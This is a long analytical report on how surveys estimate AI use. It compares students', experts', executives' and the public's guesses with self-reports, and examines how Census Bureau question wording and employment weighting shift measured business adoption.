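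Other campuses are also a poor guide to Chicago because AI use varies so much among them. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28 percent of students had never used generative AI during the school year, and only 13 percent had used it often or very often. In Henricksen and Gallagher's study, 84 percent of students used it at least weekly that same spring.

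### Groups with more users gave higher estimates

At Middlebury, majors and demographic groups with more AI users gave slightly higher estimates of use across the college, as homophily or the false consensus effect would predict. The share who used AI at least occasionally ranged from 53 to 81 percent across groups, while average estimates ranged only from 64 to 69 percent. If students had assumed that the whole college resembled their own group, the estimates would have differed by 28 points instead of 5. Majors and demographic groups are only rough substitutes for circles of friends, so friends may influence estimates more than this comparison suggests.

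Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate AI use among Middlebury students in general. The groups with the most users gave the highest estimates, which were therefore the furthest from the rate for the whole college. Contractor and Reyes write that the largest overestimates came from groups with lower adoption, such as women, white students and humanities majors, which is true if one compares each group's estimate with its own rate of use.

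Computing students might overestimate AI use more than other students do, since so many of them use it. In Henricksen and Gallagher's survey, 12 of the 20 computing and data science students used AI at least four times a week, compared with 9 of the 59 in the humanities and arts. For *Perceived Adoption, Calibrated Mistrust, and Career Anxiety*, Causio and Sheoran surveyed 119 people at a University of Pennsylvania event in February 2026 for students who build things with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two-thirds had taken a course in AI or machine learning, and 81 percent said their peers used chatbots daily or almost daily. Causio and Sheoran did not ask about respondents' own use, so it is unclear whether this was an overestimate, and the peers of people who attend such an event may well use AI every day.

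In the same survey, 85 percent of respondents thought that at least some of their peers paid for AI. At Middlebury, only 11.4 percent of AI users paid for it. Both figures can be accurate even on the same campus, because a student needs only a few paying friends to say "yes". The first figure therefore doesn't show that paying for AI is common.

Evidence from computing courses is mixed on whether students conceal their AI use. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS*, Dickey, Kuperus and colleagues (2025) surveyed students in three computer science courses and one engineering course before and after a lesson on using AI responsibly. In the lesson, students criticised a chatbot's answers in class and then had to use a chatbot for part of their homework. The researchers obtained 826 pairs of answers about use, 773 from the computer science courses. In those courses, students became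 more comfortable using AI for homework and debugging. They reported using it more often for debugging, but about as often as before for homework and projects.

If shame had lowered the reported figures, students might have admitted to more homework use once their own instructors had assigned AI use. They did not, which is slight evidence against concealment. The test is weak, though, because the increase for debugging could be new use, greater honesty or both, and some students may have become more honest about homework while cutting back on AI. The researchers also had to link each student's two sets of answers, which may have made some students cautious.

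### What usage logs would settle

Logs of the surveyed students' actual AI use would supply $t$, the missing number in the equation, but none of these campus studies has them. Researchers with logs could subtract the self-reported rate from the logged rate to measure concealment, and the logged rate from the average estimate to measure overestimation. Dickey and colleagues hope that future researchers will compare survey answers with records of behaviour.

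Contractor and Reyes checked their survey of Middlebury students against two earlier studies of chat logs. Handa and colleagues examined Claude conversations from people with university email addresses, and Ammari and colleagues analysed ChatGPT logs that undergraduates at another American university had agreed to share. Explaining concepts, summarising and editing were common in both the logs and the survey, which Contractor and Reyes take as a sign that social desirability bias did not drive their results. The comparison suggests that users described their activities fairly accurately. But the logs come only from people who use AI, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the 17.5 percent of Middlebury students who reported no use were hiding it.

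A better study would survey students first and ask for their logs afterwards, so that expecting a check did not change their answers. It would need logs from phones as well as laptops, and from every chatbot a student might use. Students with something to hide would probably be the least willing to share their logs, so the researchers would have to report how those who refused had answered the survey. They would also have to replace "regularly" with something like "at least once in the past seven days" in the questions about both the students and their peers, because logs can't show what a student meant by "regularly".

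## Experts, managers and the public guessing how much others use AI

Students can see one another's screens, but AI researchers have less to go on when they estimate how often Americans use AI, as do executives when they estimate how many of their employees use it. Surveys seem to show that AI experts guess much too high, executives too low, and the general public slightly too low. But these results depend on which figure is used as the true rate, and choosing a different one can reverse them.

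### AI experts and the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares two surveys from 2024. In August, 5,410 adults estimated how often they interact with AI. Between August and October, 1,013 AI experts estimated how often "people in the U.S." do.

| Answer | Experts, about Americans | Adults, about themselves |
|---|---|---|
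| Almost constantly | 29 percent | 4 percent |
| Several times a day | 50 percent | 23 percent |
| About once a day | 8 percent | 13 percent |
| Several times a week | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| Less often | 4 percent | 43 percent |

Among experts, 79 percent chose "several times a day" or more, compared with 27 percent of adults. EMARKETER, a market research firm, treats the difference as an error by the experts in *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, and write only that experts believe the public engages with AI more than the public reports.

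Experts probably work among people who use AI more than most adults do. Pew Research Center drew its experts from presenters and authors at 21 AI-related conferences, and 98 percent of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults. Of those users, 61 percent of the experts and 33 percent of the adults found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts who judge the public's AI use by colleagues like these will overestimate it. But Pew didn't ask experts how often they interact with AI themselves, so its survey can't show whether the heaviest users gave the highest estimates.

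The 52-point gap also exaggerates any error, because each expert had to choose one answer for the whole country. Asking Chicago students about the typical student creates the same problem.

Comparing medians avoids this problem. The median expert answered "several times a day", while the median adult answered "several times a week", two steps lower. Experts who were estimating the mean would have been closer. Suppose "almost constantly" means 20 times a day, "several times" means four, and "less often" means once a month. The adults' answers would then average about two interactions a day, because the 4 percent who answered "almost constantly" account for two-fifths of the total. An expert could reasonably describe that average as "several times a day", but not as "almost constantly".

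### AI that people do not recognise

Adults can report using AI only when they notice it. Navigation apps use AI to predict traffic, and social media companies use it to choose which posts people see. Most AI experts know this, but many members of the public may not.

Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 adults in late 2024. In the past week, 36 percent said they had used a product containing AI, but 99 percent had used at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as containing it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that these included navigation apps, social media and virtual assistants. It also mistakenly reported that 64 percent knew they had used AI, when that is roughly the share who did not. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, compares people who use AI unknowingly to people who eat a takeaway dinner without knowing all the ingredients.

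People were using AI without recognising it years before ChatGPT. By then, a Gallup survey with Northeastern University had already found that the vast majority of Americans used consumer products with elements of AI, such as streaming services and navigation apps. Pew Research Center reports in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* that regular internet users are more likely to be aware of AI in their lives.

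If these products count, the experts may well have been right and the public may have underestimated its own use. The Gallup survey can't confirm this, because it covers a week and the experts' answers are about a day. Someone who checks a map once a week is among the 99 percent but doesn't interact with AI several times a day. Many people do look at a social media feed that often, though.

The wording of the questions may also have widened the gap between experts and the public. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) shows that members of the public first read a short definition of AI as something designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", while experts received no definition. A member of the public could reasonably conclude from those examples that a social media feed doesn't count as AI, while an expert could reasonably include it.

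Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks about interacting with AI or using it. In August 2024, 57 percent of adults told Pew they interacted with AI at least several times a week. About three months later, only 36 percent told Gallup they had used a product with AI in it during the past week. Both organisations survey representative panels, and AI use was not falling. Part of the difference may be that people can interact with AI without using a product of their own, for example when they reach a company's automated telephone service.

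Pew has asked adults the same question about interacting with AI since 2022, and Gottfried and colleagues give the results.

| Survey | Almost constantly | Several times a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 5 percent | 23 percent | 28 percent |
| February 2024 | 4 percent | 18 percent | 22 percent |
| August 2024 | 4 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent |
| June 2025 | 5 percent | 26 percent | 31 percent |
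| February 2026 | 7 percent | 29 percent | 36 percent |

ChatGPT was less than three weeks old at the time of the December 2022 survey, so most of that 28 percent must have been thinking of other kinds of AI. The total then fell by 6 points while chatbots were spreading, perhaps because people had begun to take "AI" to mean chatbots and stopped counting other kinds. In 2026, when Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 3 percent search engines, 2 percent virtual assistants, and 2 percent social media.

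Many people count more than chatbots when they report how often they interact with AI. In February 2026, 36 percent of adults told Pew they interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 16 percent used a chatbot that often. If people answered both questions consistently, at least 20 percent of adults were counting something besides chatbots. Pew also dropped its definition of AI from an earlier question in the 2026 survey, which may explain some of the increase since 2025.

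AI-written search summaries are easier to notice than the AI in a map. Sixty percent of adults said they read them, 30 percent said they did not, and 10 percent were unsure. Since 49 percent use chatbots, at least 11 percent of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. The question was whether people "ever" read the summaries, so the answers don't support claims about use several times a day.

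The experts were almost certainly wrong if "interact" means opening a chatbot. Only a third of adults had ever used one when the experts answered, and even in 2026 only 16 percent used one several times a day. If "interact" includes using products with AI built in, the experts' answers are plausible, and the 27 percent figure mostly reflects how much AI the public recognises.

### Messages written with AI

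The message-writing study by Zhu and Molnar seems to show the opposite error. In November 2024, participants estimated how many Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, and how many did so at least weekly. They then gave the same estimates for their friends, relatives and close colleagues.

| Use of chatbots for messages | Average estimate for Americans | Average estimate for close others | Participants' own use |
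|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | 42.4 percent | 34.0 percent | 45.7 percent, in the past two weeks |
| At least weekly | 31.6 percent | 24.8 percent | 37.9 percent, on two or more days in two weeks |

Zhu and Molnar conclude that people consistently underestimate this use, especially among those close to them. Their choice of periods is cautious, since the number of people who have ever done something can't be smaller than the number who did it in the past two weeks. But the "true" rate comes entirely from the participants, so it is a poor guide to the national rate.

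The 647 participants were members of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. About 60 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the American average, and 72 percent had used a chatbot in the past two weeks. Three months earlier, only 33 percent of the adults in Pew's representative sample had ever used one. People who do paid online tasks are probably more likely than most to use chatbots.

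People who use chatbots to write messages are a subset of chatbot users, so the national rate cannot exceed Pew's 33 percent. The participants' average guess of 42.4 percent was therefore at least 9 points too high. Neither the growth of AI use that autumn nor a higher estimate of use supports the original conclusion, because both leave the rate below the participants' guess. Pew found that 34 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT in early 2025, and Bick and his colleagues put all generative AI use among people under 65 at 39.6 percent in late 2024.

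The overestimate was probably larger than 9 points. Among participants who had used a chatbot in the past two weeks, 63 percent had used one for messages (45.7/72.0). If the same share of the 33 percent of adults who had ever used a chatbot had used one for messages, that would be about 21 percent of American adults. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because they had longer than two weeks to try it.

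Zhu and Molnar tested the average guess of 42.4 percent against 45.7 percent as if the second figure were exact. With 647 participants, that figure has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point difference. The 6.3-point difference for weekly use is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but it still describes Prolific members better than it describes Americans in general.

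The estimates for close friends and colleagues are harder to judge, because nobody asked those people about their own use. The figure of 34.0 percent was too low if participants' friends resembled them, and too high if the friends resembled the country as a whole. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer to believe that those close to them write their own messages. A simpler possibility is that people can't tell when a chatbot helped with a friend's well-edited message.

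Before these questions, an experiment tested whether people suspect AI when they read a message. Each participant read an email from "Alex", who was a grateful friend, an applicant for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or a colleague commenting on a marketing project. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had written the whole message, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score with an average near zero.

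| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants who knew nothing about AI use rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written the message, so they apparently did not suspect a chatbot. Those who knew it could be either may have weighed the two possibilities by their probability. If so, the probability they gave to a chatbot was

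$$p_{AI} = \frac{0.13 - 0.39}{-0.94 - 0.39} \approx 0.195$$

or 19.4 percent before rounding. Zhu and Molnar regard the resulting impressions as overly positive, given how many participants used chatbots for messages. But the share of people who sometimes do this is much larger than the share of messages they write this way. Participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16 percent of days. Even if they had used one for every message on those days, 19.4 percent would not be a low estimate for a typical message. A cover letter may be more likely than most messages to come from a chatbot, yet participants gave it the lowest probability of the four, 14.3 percent.

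The calculation also assumes that people punish a sender in proportion to their suspicion. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may not, since wrongly accusing a friend can be worse than being fooled.

### Executives and their employees

McKinsey's *Superagency in the Workplace* (2025) compared executives' guesses about employees' AI use with employees' own reports. The consultancy surveyed 238 senior executives and 3,613 employees, most of them American, in late 2024. The executives estimated that 4 percent of employees used generative AI for at least 30 percent of their daily work, while 13 percent of employees said they did.

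It is hard to judge what counts as 30 percent of one's daily work. An employee who uses a chatbot for five minutes on each of three tasks, out of ten in an eight-hour day, has used AI for 30 percent of the tasks but about 3 percent of the time. If employees count tasks and executives count hours, both can be right. The employees surveyed also did not necessarily work for the executives surveyed, so an executive who guessed 4 percent could have been right about their own company. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives believe their staff are ahead of them.

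Even a perfectly informed executive would need to know which definition to use. Three figures from February 2026 differ by 22 points.

| Source | What counts as use at work | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Tom's Hardware | Any use during the year | 50 percent |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38 percent |
| Gallup, in Tom's Hardware | Daily or weekly use | 28 percent |

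Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes the survey of 23,717 employees behind the Gallup figures. An executive who guessed that 35 percent of employees use AI would be 15 points too low by the broadest definition of use and 7 points too high by the narrowest.

Executives nevertheless have good reason to guess too low, because they can't see some of the use. Using AI tools at work without the employer's approval, for instance by pasting a report into a personal ChatGPT account, is often called shadow AI. Suppose that 25 of a company's 100 employees use the chatbot it pays for, and another 15 use only their own accounts on their own phones. The company's records will show 25 users, although 40 employees use AI.

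Employees may hide such use because it breaks security rules, particularly if it involves confidential information. They may also fear that a manager who learns how quickly they finish will give them more work or conclude that a chatbot could replace them. These motives can apply even when the employer allows AI.

The experiment with Alex's emails shows another reason to keep AI use secret. Participants' impressions of Alex fell by 1.33 points when they learned a chatbot had written the message, and some called Alex lazy or insincere. Two of the four situations, the data analyst's cover letter and the colleague's feedback, were professional. However, Alex had sent the chatbot's text unchanged, and most people who edit their emails with AI rely on it less than that. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment on apologies in which the penalty was smaller when AI had only translated the text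 or corrected its grammar.

Executives can also overestimate AI use when they rely on company records. If a company buys 100 chatbot licences but only 30 employees ever log in, an executive who counts licences will overestimate the number of users by 70.

### Misjudging one's own use

All these comparisons rely on people's reports of their own AI use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present evidence that people may be poor judges of their own use as well. They recruited 498 American adults through Prolific and gave each four short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or adding 27 and 56. Participants could use a chatbot that sat below the answer box. A separate sample read tasks like these and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

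| Tasks | Share for which people said they would use AI | Share for which people used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 percent | 47 percent |
| Easy versions | 20 percent | 38 percent |
| Harder versions | 46 percent | 57 percent |

On five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3 percent of people said they would use AI, but between 21 and 54 percent of participants used it. Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realise how much they use AI on simple tasks.

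That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the people who stated a preference were not the people who did the tasks, so the results do not show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour. The researchers used a separate sample because people who had said they would work alone might then feel obliged to do so. The question also asked what people would prefer, rather than what they expected to do or had done in the past.

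The settings also differed, since someone imagining the task may have pictured opening a chatbot in another window, while participants had one directly below the answer box. Any prompt counted as use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer. Social desirability bias could also account for part of the gap, because few people want to say they would need a chatbot to add 27 and 56.

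A second experiment makes that last explanation more plausible. Yu and colleagues asked participants how long such tasks would take, and participants expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, and it made people slower on the easy tasks. People who expect AI to save them nearly a minute have a reason to use it, so a low stated preference for it is surprising unless something else, such as pride, holds them back.

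People were also more likely to use AI if they had just been using it. In a third experiment, Yu and colleagues required some participants to complete two tasks with AI and others to complete two without it, then let them all choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the remaining tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started without it. People whose use varies this much from one hour to the next will find it hard to say how often they use AI in general.

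None of this shows how large the error is in an ordinary survey. But if people do overlook brief and trivial uses, surveys that rely on self-reports will underestimate AI use.

### What determines the direction of the error

A simple model shows when people should guess too high or too low. Let $p$ be the share of people in a group who use AI, $v$ the share of those users whom an observer recognises as users, and $f$ the share of non-users whom the observer mistakes for users. The observer will estimate

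$$g = vp + f(1-p)$$

The estimate is too high when the non-users mistaken for users outnumber the users who go unnoticed, that is, when

$$p < \frac{f}{f + 1 - v}$$

Suppose observers notice 70 percent of users and mistake 10 percent of non-users for users. They will overestimate any behaviour with an adoption rate below 25 percent and underestimate any above it. If 5 percent of people use AI, observers will guess 13 percent, and if 60 percent do, they will guess 46 percent.

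Visibility determines $v$. People don't see the AI in their social media feeds, so they underestimate how often they encounter it. Employees know when they use AI at work without approval, but their employers don't see it. If McKinsey's executives had noticed three in ten of the heavy users and mistaken nobody else for one, they would have guessed 3.9 percent, close to the 4 percent they gave. Many other combinations of $v$ and $f$ would fit, so this match isn't evidence for the model.

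The model describes the people an observer can see, who can be unrepresentative because people tend to associate with others like themselves. If 98 percent of an AI expert's colleagues have used a chatbot and the expert notices only two-thirds of those users, the expert will still guess that about 65 percent of the country has used one, when the true figure is 33 percent.

Stigma can make guesses about AI use look too low or too high, depending on whom people hide their use from. Employees may hide their chatbot use from a manager but admit it in an anonymous survey, which makes the manager's guess look too low. Some students in Chicago may instead have hidden their use from the survey, which would make their friends' guesses look too high.

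A broad definition of use, such as any contact with AI in a week, raises the adoption rate $p$ and leaves more users for people to overlook, so guesses are more likely to be too low. Guesses are more likely to be too high under a narrow definition, such as using a chatbot several times a day, because there are few users to overlook and many non-users to mistake for users. AI experts can therefore be wrong about how often Americans open a chatbot and still be better judges than the public of how often Americans encounter AI.

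## How a change of question nearly doubled AI use among American firms

In the autumn of 2025, about 10 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By the middle of November 17 percent did, although few can have started using it in the weeks between. The bureau had stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and begun asking whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". The effect of the wording is unusually easy to see here because one agency put both questions to the same kind of sample within weeks, whereas most of the conflicting figures so far came from different pollsters asking different people.

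### Three wordings in three years

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers American businesses with employees, except farms. The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent, or about 20,000 responses every two weeks. Nobody knows whether the businesses that don't reply use AI more or less than those that do.

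The early years' figures below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census Bureau's results.

| First asked | Wording | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7 percent, rising to about 10 percent |
| November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3 percent, rising to 24.6 percent |
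| October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2 percent, then 25.0 percent |

All three versions of the question ask about the previous two weeks, and in November 2025 the Census Bureau kept the old list of examples, which included machine learning and voice recognition. Under the old question, adoption had been growing by about four percentage points a year, so it would have risen by less than a point in the time between the two series. The new phrase must therefore account for nearly all of the jump.

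According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the first question was deliberately limited to the use of AI in production, rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. But Tabarrok reports that 85 percent of firms using generative AI use it to write or edit documents and email, while 13 percent use it for coding. Sixty-four percent of adopters changed nothing about the business to use AI.

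Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that, according to an economist at the Bureau, changing the question meant starting over, because nobody could track adoption from 2023 onwards any more. The piece still supports the change, arguing that much American work happens in back offices and that AI is already altering it.

The new wording made the most difference where production and office work are separate. Going by the increases Allen reports, measured AI use rose from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services, which include law and accounting. Under the first question, a furniture maker that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot had to answer "no", while a law firm that drafted contracts with one could already answer "yes" because contracts are part of the service it sells.

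Joining the two series greatly overstates the growth in AI use. A rise from 10 percent in September 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 looks as if adoption more than doubled in a year. Under the new question alone, it rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in nearly eleven months, an increase of about two-fifths. The Census Bureau's change of wording had added the same 7.3 percentage points.

### The decline of September 2025

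Two months before the change, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census Bureau's figures under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with more than 250 employees, AI use had fallen from 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Gizmodo contrasted the drop with the AI industry's efforts to seem omnipresent, and cited another outlet's observation that the decline was the largest since the survey began.

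Large firms make up only about 2.2 percent of the businesses that respond, or about 440 per survey. An average over six surveys, which covers every group in the sample once, therefore uses only about 2,600 answers from large firms. If these were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the difference between two such averages would be about 1.8 points. The reported drop was barely larger than that. The chart also had seven lines, one for each size of firm, and any of them could have dipped by chance.

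The decline may still have been real for the uses the earlier question covered, but the series ended before anyone could see whether it would last. Under the broader question, the trend was clearly upward. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart with later data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which shows use among the largest firms at about 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October, as an average of six surveys.

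The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Use among firms with one to four employees then rose from less than 20 percent in the spring to 23.3 percent in Willison's October average. This was slightly higher than the share among firms with five to 19 employees, so adoption does not rise steadily with size.

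### The first answers about "Super Intelligence"

The Census Bureau changed the question again for the survey it began on 19 October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump renamed AI. Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The question also now lists examples of uses, including "virtual SI agents for customer service", instead of technologies such as voice recognition. The unfamiliar name could make businesses less likely to say "yes", while the recognisable examples could make them more likely to.

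Kent Applied gives the first two results under the new name as 24.2 and 25.0 percent, against 24.6 percent in the last survey under the old one. Consecutive surveys go to different businesses, so comparing each group with its own answers 12 weeks earlier is a better test of whether growth paused. The first group to see the new name went from 21.8 to 24.2 percent, a rise of 2.4 points, and the next group rose by 2.6 points. In the six surveys before the change, the equivalent rises ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points. The new wording therefore had no visible effect on the share of businesses that said "yes", although a small effect could be hidden in the noise.

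The renaming may have affected other answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of unsure businesses rose to 13.9 percent after the renaming, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The share was 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. Since the share of "yes" answers did not fall, most of the additional unsure businesses would probably have said "no" before.

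### 18, 41 and 78 percent

Surveys of AI at work disagreed long before the Census Bureau reworded its question. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed the surveys then available and found adoption rates from 5 to about 40 percent among firms, and from 20 to 40 percent among workers. Allen's comparison for the Federal Reserve, introduced at the start, is more useful because it covers three good surveys, all from the end of 2025.

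| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18 percent of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people every quarter | Generative AI for one's job | 41 percent of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Any of seven kinds of AI technology at the firm | Firms employing 78 percent of the labour force |

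Economists have run the Real-Time Population Survey online since 2020 and added questions about generative AI in August 2024. People read a definition that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part of the survey, which uses each worker's occupation to identify their ten most important tasks and measures AI use for each one.

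This series also shows an apparent decline in AI use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts use at work at 33 percent in August 2024. Allen's growth figures imply that it was about 31 percent that November, before it climbed to 41 percent a year later.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives about AI in its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty in November 2025. The executives saw a list that included text generation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as well as robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing. An accountant who has never used AI is therefore counted in the 78 percent if the employer has a robot in its warehouse.

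### Counting employees instead of firms

The 78 percent figure is weighted by employment. If firm $i$ has $n_i$ employees, and $a_i$ is 1 if it uses AI and 0 if it does not, the two ways of counting a sample of $N$ firms are

$$\text{by firms: } \frac{\sum a_i}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{by employees: } \frac{\sum n_i a_i}{\sum n_i}$$

Without data on individual firms, one can approximate the firm-weighted and employment-weighted adoption rates by grouping firms into size classes and weighting each class's rate by its share of firms or of employment. The shares below are Allen's, and the rates are from Willison's October 2026 averages. The first rate is the simple average of four smaller classes.

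| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 percent | 26.6 percent | 22.6 percent |
| 50–99 | 2.6 percent | 7.6 percent | 27.9 percent |
| 100–249 | 1.5 percent | 9.7 percent | 33.5 percent |
| 250 or more | 0.9 percent | 56.2 percent | 40.7 percent |

Counting firms equally gives

$$0.95 \times 22.6 + 0.026 \times 27.9 + 0.015 \times 33.5 + 0.009 \times 40.7 \approx 23 \text{ percent}$$

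and counting by employees gives

$$0.266 \times 22.6 + 0.076 \times 27.9 + 0.097 \times 33.5 + 0.562 \times 40.7 \approx 34 \text{ percent}$$

The largest firms contribute less than half a percentage point to the first total and about 23 points to the second. The first total is close to the Census Bureau's national rate, which averaged 23.3 percent over the same six surveys.

The second total is probably too low, because it treats all firms with 250 or more employees alike. A firm with 50,000 employees is more likely to use AI than one with 300 and should count for far more. Census Bureau economists, who can weight each firm individually, find in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. If weighting raised the October 2026 rate in the same proportion, the weighted rate would be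 about 41 percent.

At the end of 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. As in the friendship paradox, workers who assumed that other firms were like their own would therefore overestimate adoption on average, even if they all knew whether their own employer used AI.

### What weighting leaves unexplained

Allen thinks differences in the samples and the unit of analysis are probably the biggest reason the three surveys disagree. This is plausible for the gap between the firm and worker figures. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes more than half of the gap with the 41 percent of workers who use generative AI, but less than a quarter of the gap with the third survey's 78 percent.

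The executives' unweighted answers show the same thing, with 69.4 percent of firms in the Atlanta survey using AI. The sample has a much larger share of large firms than the population does, and 27.4 percent of its firms have at least 250 employees. But if firms in that mix of sizes had used AI at the Census Bureau's October 2026 rates, only about 30 percent would have used it, less than half the share the executives reported almost a year earlier.

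A broader definition of AI explains part of the remainder. When Allen counts only large language models, the executives' weighted figure falls from 78 to 54 percent. That is still far above the Census Bureau's 32 percent, even though the Bureau's question covers AI in general. How each survey presents AI could also matter, because a list of seven technologies can remind an executive of something that a single general question would not.

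The two-week limit on the Census Bureau's question probably matters less. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35 percent of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, so asking about the previous two weeks instead of use in general would lower the 41 percent figure by at most six points.

Who answers the survey may also affect the results. If every business that told the Census Bureau it did not know had been using AI, the 18 percent would have risen to about 29 percent before weighting. That assumption is extreme, and it still leaves a large gap. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, who ran the executive survey, argue in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that senior executives have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms. Most of their respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers.

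In large firms, however, the respondent's idea of what counts as the business using AI may matter more than what they know. Even if only one employee in 50 used AI in a given fortnight, and each did so independently, a firm with 250 employees would have a 99 percent chance of having at least one user, so almost every large firm must contain people who use AI. Yet in October 2026 about 59 percent of large firms did not answer "yes" to the Census Bureau. Many of their respondents presumably did not think a few colleagues using chatbots counted. Allen suggests respondents may still read the reworded question as referring to substantial use, as its predecessor did.

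*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* supports this explanation. The Census Bureau asked separately about use by employees, and 23 percent of firms said their employees used AI in their work, while 18 percent used it in a business function. Some firms reported that employees used AI but the business did not. Others reported the reverse, as a shop might if software set its prices automatically and no employee used a chatbot.

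The 23 percent of firms that report using AI employ 41 percent of workers, the same as the share of workers who say they use generative AI. The share employed at firms that use AI should be well above the share who use it themselves, because those firms also employ people who do not use it. Unless nearly everyone at those firms uses AI, either businesses are still underreporting their employees' use or workers are overreporting their own.

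Executives may also say "yes" because, as Allen suggests, they feel pressure to present AI as a sign of efficiency. That would fit a figure as high as 78 percent, but other answers from some of the same executives are evidence against large-scale exaggeration. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, yet 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the past three years and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. They said they used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Executives keen to impress could have claimed more. Still, these answers do not rule out some exaggeration, because saying "yes" to a list of technologies commits executives to much less than claiming a gain in productivity.

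The business press reports still higher figures. In 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that McKinsey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36 percent of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. With so many large organisations in the sample, the survey is no guide to the share of all businesses that use AI.

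### The comparison with Europe

Before November 2025, surveys of workers showed more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms showed the opposite. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and fellow economists trace most of this contradiction to differences in the survey questions. The main European survey, which covers 32 countries, lists eight technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any business purpose, then asks which purposes.

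Among firms in the European Union that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 21 percent for production. A survey that asked only about production would miss most of these firms. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production.

About 7 percent of American firms used AI in producing goods or services in early 2025, compared with about 4 percent in the European Union. In Europe, only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. The economists used the relationship in Europe between this narrow measure and AI use for any purpose to predict that 34 percent of American firms would report using AI for any purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands.

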